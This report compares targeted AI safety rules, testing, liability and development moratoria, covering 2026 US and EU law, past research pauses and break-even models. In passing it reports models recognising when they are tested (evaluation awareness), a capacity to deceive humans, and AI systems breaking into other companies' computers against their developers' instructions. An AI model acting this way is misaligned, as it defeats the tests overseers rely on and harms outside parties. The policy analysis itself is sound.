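# Targeted AI safety rules, mandatory testing and liability as alternatives to a moratorium on AI development

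## What targeted AI rules and development moratoria are

Targeted AI rules are legal duties that apply only to specific AI models, developers or uses, which lawmakers choose because of the harm they could do. Such a rule might require the makers of the most capable models to test whether those models help people build biological weapons, or require a hospital to check a diagnostic tool on its own patients before doctors rely on it. A development moratorium is a legal halt to building AI systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. People propose both because they worry that AI systems could do serious harm. Unlike a moratorium, targeted rules let developers keep building these systems while meeting legal duties.

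Most targeted rules concern either frontier models or high-stakes deployments. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Laws often define it by the computing power used to train it, which the developer can estimate before training starts. The usual concern with these models is catastrophic risk, which recent US bills define roughly as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A high-stakes deployment is a use of an AI system where an error can cost life, health, liberty, livelihood or critical services. The system does not have to be advanced. For example, US judges have for years consulted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing.

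The press tends to call all of this "AI legislation", which is misleading. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, cites Colorado's AI Act, which addresses bias in automated decisions, and California's SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models. Both have been called landmark AI laws, but they have almost no aims in common. A legislator who misses the difference may assume that one omnibus bill is enough. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

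### Before harm and after it

Some rules apply before anyone is hurt. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before proceeding. Pre-deployment testing must be completed before a system is released or put to a given use. Disclosure rules require the developer to publish its safety plans or test results. Some proposals would give part of the checking to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures.

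Other rules apply once harm has occurred. They can require a developer to pay penalties to the state or, under liability rules, to compensate the people harmed. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it took care. If a defect in a model costs its users $10 million even though the developer ran every test a careful firm would run, the developer owes nothing under negligence and $10 million under strict liability.

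A government issues an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent danger. Such an order is harder to classify because the model already exists and may be in use, but the worst harm may still be avoidable.

Curl and Rozenshtein count liability as both preventive and responsive, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. That reason weakens when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. A developer with $200 million in assets that causes $5 billion in damage can pay only 4 percent of the bill, and its owners lose no more than they would from a $200 million accident. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages it could owe and so is under-deterred by them. A legislature can also weaken liability on purpose by offering a safe harbor, which is full or partial protection from liability in return for meeting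 a standard. If that standard were an IVO's approval, a developer's approval status before any harm occurred would affect how much it owed afterward.

Which kind of rule is better depends on the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is most valuable when the damage is irreversible or happens quickly. A cyberattack on a power grid leaves little time to respond, and a court judgment years later will not undo an injury. But writing a preventive rule requires predicting the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and a bad prediction can produce a rule that is far too broad. Waiting until harm occurs lets a society learn from real accidents, but people are hurt in those accidents.

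The costs also fall on different people. Developers pay for compliance first and usually pass the cost on to customers. Under liability, victims bear the loss first, then have to find a lawyer and prove a case. If a million people each lose $30, there may be no lawsuit at all. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that a workable regime needs both kinds of rule. A regime with only one would probably struggle to handle both a grid attack and a slow accumulation of bad loan decisions.

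A further weakness of testing, peculiar to AI, is that a capable model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its behavior in the test may then be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. A rough precedent is the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

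### Building a model and using one

Rules also differ in whom they bind. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a chain of seven kinds of actor: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, supporting platforms and end users. Rules on building a model bind the developer or its suppliers, while rules on use bind whoever deploys or uses the model.

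Rules that apply earlier in the AI supply chain are less targeted. A limit on chips affects both cancer research and malware, while a duty on hospitals affects only hospitals. But chip makers are easier for a regulator to monitor because there are far fewer of them than hospitals. A developer may not know what its customers will do with a model, which is a reason to regulate use. However, a rule on use comes too late if the model can do damage before it has any customers.

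A development moratorium applies before harm occurs, and it restricts building AI systems, not just using them. It therefore has the full strengths of preventive rules but also their main defect, since it stops the harmless uses of a future model along with the dangerous ones. Curl and Rozenshtein endorse no particular AI policy, but they recommend strengthening defenses where possible, for instance by using AI to find and patch software flaws, over restricting dangerous capabilities. They argue that restrictions tempt people to work around them and that enforcing them usually means concentrating power. They accept that restriction may be the only thing that works for some harms, and give nuclear weapons as the example.

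### Three things called an "AI moratorium"

In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Johnson was speaking of a development moratorium. The title of one US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, suggests a measure of this kind. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.) American politicians and journalists also use "moratorium" for two other things.

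One kind of moratorium is a halt to data center construction. Data centers are buildings full of chips where developers train and run their models, and some US counties have temporarily stopped approving new ones. The motives are often local. In a letter to the candidates for Senate leader, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) mentioned families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water. A construction halt could slow AI by making computing power scarcer. But it would also delay data centers that have little to do with AI, and developers could keep training more capable models in existing centers or in other countries.

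The other is a freeze on state AI laws, in which Congress would bar states from enforcing their own AI rules for some years. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze from a budget bill, and much of the coverage called that provision "the AI moratorium". The idea came back in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft with a shorter freeze. In the same month, the White House offered to back federal online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026).

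A freeze on state laws stops regulation but not AI development, so it is nearly the opposite of a development moratorium. Someone who wants AI companies to move faster could consistently support the freeze and oppose the moratorium. Of the three, only the development moratorium is an alternative to targeted rules in the sense used here, because only it would directly forbid developers to build more capable systems.

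The line between a moratorium and a targeted rule is not always clear. Hickenlooper's letter also proposed that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. On paper, this is a targeted rule because it would prohibit one method of development without limiting how capable AI systems could become. But if developers had come to depend on AI for most of their research, a broadly worded ban could stop them about as completely as a moratorium would.

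### One model, from training to a hospital ward

A hypothetical developer plans to train a frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, three times the threshold in California's frontier law. It has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁹ together, so training takes 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds, a little under six months. For the next two months the developer's own staff use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments, a practice called internal deployment. Testing for release takes another month, and customers get the model at the end of month nine. A software company uses it to build a tool that reads patients' notes and warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital starts using the tool in month 15.

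| Stage | Rules that can apply beforehand | Rules that can apply once something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training (months 1–6) | Development moratorium; license to train; published safety plan | Penalties for training without permission |
| Internal deployment (months 7–8) | Tests before staff use the model; security against theft | Incident reports; penalties; liability to outsiders |
| Testing and release (month 9) | Pre-deployment testing for catastrophic risk; IVO assessment; power to block release | Incident reports; emergency order; liability |
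| Hospital use (from month 15) | Tests of the tool on the hospital's own patients; regulator's approval as a medical device | Liability of the hospital, the software company or the developer |

A moratorium applies at the first row. If the planned model is above the permitted level of capability, training never begins and nothing in the later rows happens, including any good the sepsis tool would have done. A license requirement could stop the same training run, but the regulator would decide case by case.

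Drafters can easily overlook internal deployment. A law that requires tests "before release" puts no duty on the developer in months seven and eight, although thieves could already steal the model and it could damage any system that staff have let it access. To cover those two months, the law has to include internal use explicitly.

The tests in month nine are a poor guide to how the model will perform in the hospital. A model can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still misread a nurse's abbreviations. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and the tool misses 50 of them. Doctors notice 40 of the 50 in time, but the other ten die, though an earlier warning would have saved them. Ten deaths in ten separate cases fall well outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If 100 similar hospitals buy the tool, 1,000 patients die a year, and the software company's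 lawyers could still argue that no single incident had harmed more than 50 people. Rules for frontier models would not cover these deaths, but rules for high-stakes deployments could. Liability could too, if a court can settle which of the three organizations should have caught the error. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest looking for the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Here that might be the hospital, which has the patients' records, or the software company, which set the threshold for a warning.

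### The political situation in late 2026

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Congress has several competing bills but has passed no comparable law. The broadest bill is the FRONTIER Act, whose House sponsors want uniform national standards and independent audits. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, and one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Stan (2026)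 reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. In mid-September, Roll Call judged that no bill had a critical mass of support. President Trump had just called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

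Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). AI then became an issue in the contest for Senate leader. Hickenlooper's letter asked for a "day-one plan" with strong third-party evaluation and suggested a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, the challenger, responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He lost to Chuck Schumer on December 1, reportedly by 38 votes to 12. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to Rosenberg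 (2026, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’*). Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes, so a federal AI law that Trump opposes would need at least eleven Republican senators, as well as a two-thirds vote in the House.

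## Deciding between targeted rules and a moratorium

The clearest proposal for a development moratorium before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

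The pause covers advanced AI in general. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. People who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

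These provisions reach further than the bill's title suggests. The previous section's hypothetical developer with 50,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in under six days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure, so the pause would stop companies from training models weaker than many they already sell. The bill also defines superintelligence broadly, since a system only has to match people across many tasks, not far exceed them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could argue that the permanent ban already covers such a model. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including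 the capacity to deceive humans, which researchers have found in existing models.

Once the pause ends, the only restriction left on systems below superintelligence is a licensing regime, which is a targeted rule. For those systems, the disagreement is partly about whether developers should wait while the government writes the rules. The president would have a lot of influence over how long they wait, because he nominates the head of the department. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules, and one who liked it could extend it by moving slowly.

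Sanders had proposed a construction halt six months earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The ban would cover any site that ran AI models at scale, or that could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers shared in the gains, and prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills. Because the conditions also cover union jobs and climate change, a law that addressed only dangerous models would not end the moratorium. The bill would also prohibit exports of chips for AI use to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder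 for developers to move construction abroad.

The idea of a pause is older than either bill. In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. No leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company that July. A shorter statement followed in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This ban could last indefinitely, whereas the 2023 pause could have ended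 after six months regardless of what had been learned.

### The case for a halt

Societies can learn from most accidents, but nobody could apply the lessons of one that killed everyone or left people permanently unable to control AI systems. The findings of the data center bill quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Someone who thought both estimates were far too high could still favor a halt, since few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

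A test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that one is safe, which weakens the argument from supporters of targeted rules that tests would catch a dangerous model in time. If testers try 500 ways of getting help with a weapon and all of them fail, they have learned only about those 500 ways, and the model may have behaved well because it recognized the test. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) with high confidence. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a regulator required to allow only safe models would have to either impose what amounts to a long moratorium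 or approve models by guesswork.

The remaining argument is that companies will not stop by themselves, though several have promised to. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists commitments from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if it outran their safeguards, and says that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honor these. It appeared in September, shortly after all three companies had acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Common Dreams quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", and his company released Astra the same week.

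In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), illustrated the pressure with rough numbers. If a company believes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads and 60 percent if a rival does, then by its own estimate, dropping out makes the world more dangerous. Every company can reason this way, but they can't all be the safest. A law that binds all of them would remove this excuse for not slowing down, at least within one country.

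In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the size of the risks depends on how carefully developers build AI, rather than being fixed, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". This claim is central to the case for continuing development, but the evidence for it is thin. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but objects that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. Good results with current models are weak evidence about models that could outwit the people checking them.

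Axios describes a view that warnings of doom are another form of hype for the AI industry and that society should focus on harms at a human scale. People who hold this view would prioritize rules for high-stakes deployments, such as the sepsis tool that misses patients, and would see little use in banning systems that do not exist.

### The case for targeted rules

A halt would also harm people, although nobody can identify them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If an AI-designed drug would save 100,000 lives a year, a pause that delays it by two years would result in 200,000 more deaths. Nuclear power is the usual precedent for this kind of harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) attribute hundreds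 of thousands of premature deaths to air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy could have prevented, and blame regulatory barriers for nuclear energy's high cost.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Hospitals could keep using existing models and researchers could build smaller ones, which would avoid part of the loss. But the threshold is low enough that many of the models Amodei has in mind would exceed it. A stronger reply is that cures would still arrive after a two-year delay, while people killed in a global catastrophe would lose all later cures. The strength of this argument depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the two sides dispute.

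Politicians' most common objection to a moratorium is foreign competition. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Amodei estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so an American pause longer than that could put Chinese developers in front. Winter and Bullock argue that restricting research in democracies might not lower the long-term chance of catastrophe at all, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

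Lifland assumes the same short lead but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a lead of a few months doesn't give the United States time for many years of safety research, so it needs a deal with China, and pausing now would show that it is serious. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The only loss from trying would then be the lead that the United States gave up during the talks. Sanders and Casar's bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would not depend on getting one.

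It is less clear which option is easier to enforce. Under a moratorium, a government can look for large training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Targeted rules are harder to check because inspectors must judge whether a model is safe, not just whether someone trained it. However, a moratorium becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a limit of 10²⁵ operations permits increasingly dangerous models each year unless the regulator keeps lowering it. The reward for cheating also grows, because anyone who trains in secret has no legal competitors.

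The last argument for continuing is that people learn about a technology by using it. Winter and Bullock point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress passed it to get ahead of home taping, but personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. They also argue that a regulatory regime is hard to change once it exists. Their proposal is lighter than most targeted rules. They oppose both strict licensing and moratoria, and want governments to spend heavily on expertise and information so that governments can regulate competently if needed.

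Amodei used to think a pause was pointless for a related reason. In 2023, he writes, nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them would have revealed little about dangerous AI. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight and believes that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. That undercuts the argument from learning. If so much remains to be learned from existing models, researchers could study them for a year or two without training larger ones. Amodei still wants to slow down rather than stop, because of China, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be developed safely.

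### What would change their minds

Each side has named conditions under which it would switch, but few of them are precise. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what finding would persuade it. He has also said that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined. The last two conditions depend on what others do, so a verified agreement with China would largely meet them.

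Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive regulatory response could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting". They published this in April 2026, before the break-ins that Sanders cites. Those break-ins did little damage but involved systems acting against their developers' instructions, so it is debatable whether they qualify.

On the other side, Lifland would resume development if negotiations with China failed, and would otherwise wait for high confidence that developers know how to build the most dangerous systems safely. The signatories of the 2025 statement would accept superintelligence after a scientific consensus and public support, but do not say who would measure either. Sanders and Casar would lift their pause once the new department and its rules were in place, but give no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence.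 A legislator drafting a moratorium could improve on all of these by specifying what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence.

### How past pauses worked

Biologists have tried a moratorium twice. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. By most accounts scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules binding on the researchers it funded. It loosened them over the following years as experiments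 continued and the feared harms did not appear.

The pause lasted about seven months and did not stop the technology, which scientists had used to produce human insulin in bacteria by 1978. But conditions for a pause were unusually good because few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. The reassuring evidence came mostly from experiments that scientists carried out under the new rules, which the moratorium had given them time to write.

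The second pause applied to federal funding. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. About 20 projects were affected at first, and the NIH later exempted roughly half of them. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue throughout. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals one by one under a procedure that had taken three years to produce. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

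The only recent example in AI is a delay at a single company. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text and other data.) He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

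The delay has a much smaller effect in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of pause, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they have, then use the improved methods in the delayed run.

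Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training each new frontier model it would not use that model for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei has proposed that legislators require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect is larger because the wait recurs with every new model:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
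| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock conclude in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he says is needed. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so the two sets of estimates are not independent, and nobody has yet been able to check such a model against a real slowdown. Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, compares Amodei's offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) to slowing from 90 kilometers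 per hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These cases are little guide to how a compulsory, international halt to a profitable technology would turn out, because nobody has tried one. But they suggest that a pause's scope matters more than its length. A law modeled on Anthropic's delay would restrict training runs, leave research alone and gain very little time.

### A model of irreversible damage

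Economists have studied a version of this choice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at the start, but people become more confident as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster does come, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology only when

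extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss if stuck is the value today of all the old technology's future output plus all the net damage from the new one.

Suppose a sector produces $1 million a year with the old technology and would produce $1.2 million with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would cause a net loss of $0.6 million a year. People discount the future at 5 percent a year. The old technology's output grows at 1 percent, so its future output has a present value of $1 million ÷ (0.05 − 0.01), or $25 million. The new technology's output and damage both grow at 3 percent, so the future damage has a present value of $0.6 million ÷ (0.05 − 0.03), or $30 million.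 A sector stuck with the new technology after a disaster therefore loses $55 million. If λ is 10 percent and η is 50 percent, the expected loss is μ × $2.75 million a year, so the $0.2 million annual gain justifies switching only if μ is below 7.3 percent.

If the new technology grows at 4 percent instead of 3, the future damage doubles to $60 million, the loss if the sector is stuck rises to $85 million, and μ must now fall below 4.7 percent. The paper's surprising result is that when damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, even though it makes the technology more valuable. Waiting also gives up relatively little, since most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. The result can reverse briefly at the beginning, because faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one.

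Acemoglu and Lensman model when to use a new technology, not whether to develop it, though people sometimes cite their work in support of a moratorium. In the model, the technology keeps improving even if no sector has adopted it. Their results most directly support a targeted rule. They find that taxes set separately for each sector could produce the best outcome. Where such taxes are impractical, the government can still help by prohibiting the technology in the sectors with the largest potential for harm until the risk is low enough. They also find that firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage, which is a reason to make them pay for more of it.

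Two of the model's assumptions favor caution: there are no foreign rivals, and people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. With λ at 10 percent, a year without a disaster lowers μ from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent, even if nobody has adopted the technology. The recombinant DNA case suggests that real learning depends more on use. The model also assumes that sectors are safe until they adopt, which favors less caution, because an AI model could do damage while its developer was still testing it.

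### A break-even calculation

A legislator can compare the two policies with four numbers. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Targeted rules would cut its probability by 40 percent and a pause would cut it by 60 percent, but the pause would cost $480 billion more, mostly in delayed benefits. The pause is worth the extra money if

initial probability × (60% − 40%) × $100 trillion > $480 billion

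The pause's extra cut in risk is worth $20 trillion times the initial probability, so the pause is better only if that probability exceeds 2.4 percent. At 2.4 percent, targeted rules would leave a risk of 1.44 percent and the pause would leave 0.96 percent. The difference of 0.48 percentage points, multiplied by $100 trillion, is $480 billion.

All four numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to each of them:

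| Change to the example | Pause is worth it above |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Catastrophe costs $50 trillion | 4.8% |
| Catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion | 0.24% |
| Pause costs $120 billion more than targeted rules | 0.6% |
| Pause costs $2.4 trillion more | 12% |
| Targeted rules cut the probability by only 20% | 1.2% |
| Targeted rules cut it by 55% | 9.6% |
| Pause cuts it by 90% | 0.96% |
| Pause cuts it by 45% | 9.6% |
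| Pause cuts it by 40% or less | Never |

If the loss doubles, the break-even probability halves. A loss of $100 trillion, a little less than one year of world output, would be a terrible catastrophe, but one that people recover from. Extinction would be far worse, and some advocates treat the loss as infinite. If they are right, the break-even probability falls to zero, and any chance of extinction would justify the pause.

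But this holds only if the pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than targeted rules do, and the argument about foreign rivals is a reason to doubt that it would. Suppose a US pause sends training to countries with weaker safeguards and so cuts the risk by only 35 percent. With an initial probability of 10 percent, choosing the pause over targeted rules would add $500 billion in expected losses, on top of the $480 billion in extra costs. The added losses would be greater still for a larger catastrophe. For someone who thinks the stakes are enormous, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on which policy reduces the risk more, and the cost of a pause hardly matters.

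A longer pause would cost more but could also reduce the risk further. If the $480 billion covers three years at $160 billion a year, a ten-year pause would cost $1.6 trillion. With no further reduction in risk, the break-even probability would rise to 8 percent. If the extra years allowed researchers to solve the problem, as Lifland hopes, and the reduction in risk rose to 90 percent, the break-even probability would be 3.2 percent.

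Experts disagree widely about the last input, the initial probability. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. If those estimates were 0.1 percent and 10 percent, the pause's additional protection in the original example would be worth $20 billion at the lower estimate and $2 trillion at the higher one. Two people with these estimates could therefore agree on every other number and still vote differently on a bill that costs $480 billion.

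## Choosing which models, developers and uses to cover

Targeted rules can apply to AI systems based on their intended use, the computing power used to train them, the size of their developer or the capabilities they have demonstrated. Capabilities are most closely related to the harms people fear, but they are also the hardest to establish, so existing laws rely mostly on the other criteria, even though these misclassify some systems.

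### Intended use

Most rules in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since December 2, 2026, apps that make nude images of real people without their consent. The EU classes most high-stakes deployments as high-risk. These are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, test the system and control the quality of its data. Providers of limited-risk systems such as chatbots mostly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. Makers of systems at the lowest level, such as spam filters, have almost no duties.

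Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of the two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is itself a product, or a part that keeps a product safe, if EU product law already requires an outside assessment, as with AI in a surgical robot. The second is a list of uses called Annex III, which includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A program that a student could train on a laptop is high-risk if its maker sells it for rejecting job applicants, although no rule based on computing power would cover it.

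The weakness is that the provider states the intended purpose, in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider can also decide that a system with a use listed in Annex III falls outside the class because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human's assessment. The provider has to document that judgment and register the system, but does not need prior approval. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which rules out the easiest abuses. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas already there, so covering a dangerous use in a new area requires new legislation, which takes longer.

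### Training compute

A list of covered uses is little help with a model that can do almost anything, because a chatbot that could help someone make nerve gas would not be sold for that purpose. Frontier laws instead set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois use the same number. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), although the printed bill has "10✖26", which is literally 260 but was clearly meant to be 10²⁶.

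The EU's threshold is lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and should therefore face the EU's heaviest duties for such models. Commission guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The developer with 50,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10²³ operations in 83 minutes and 10²⁶ in 58 days.

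Training compute is fairly easy to predict and check, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it performed about as well as leading American models of the time. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

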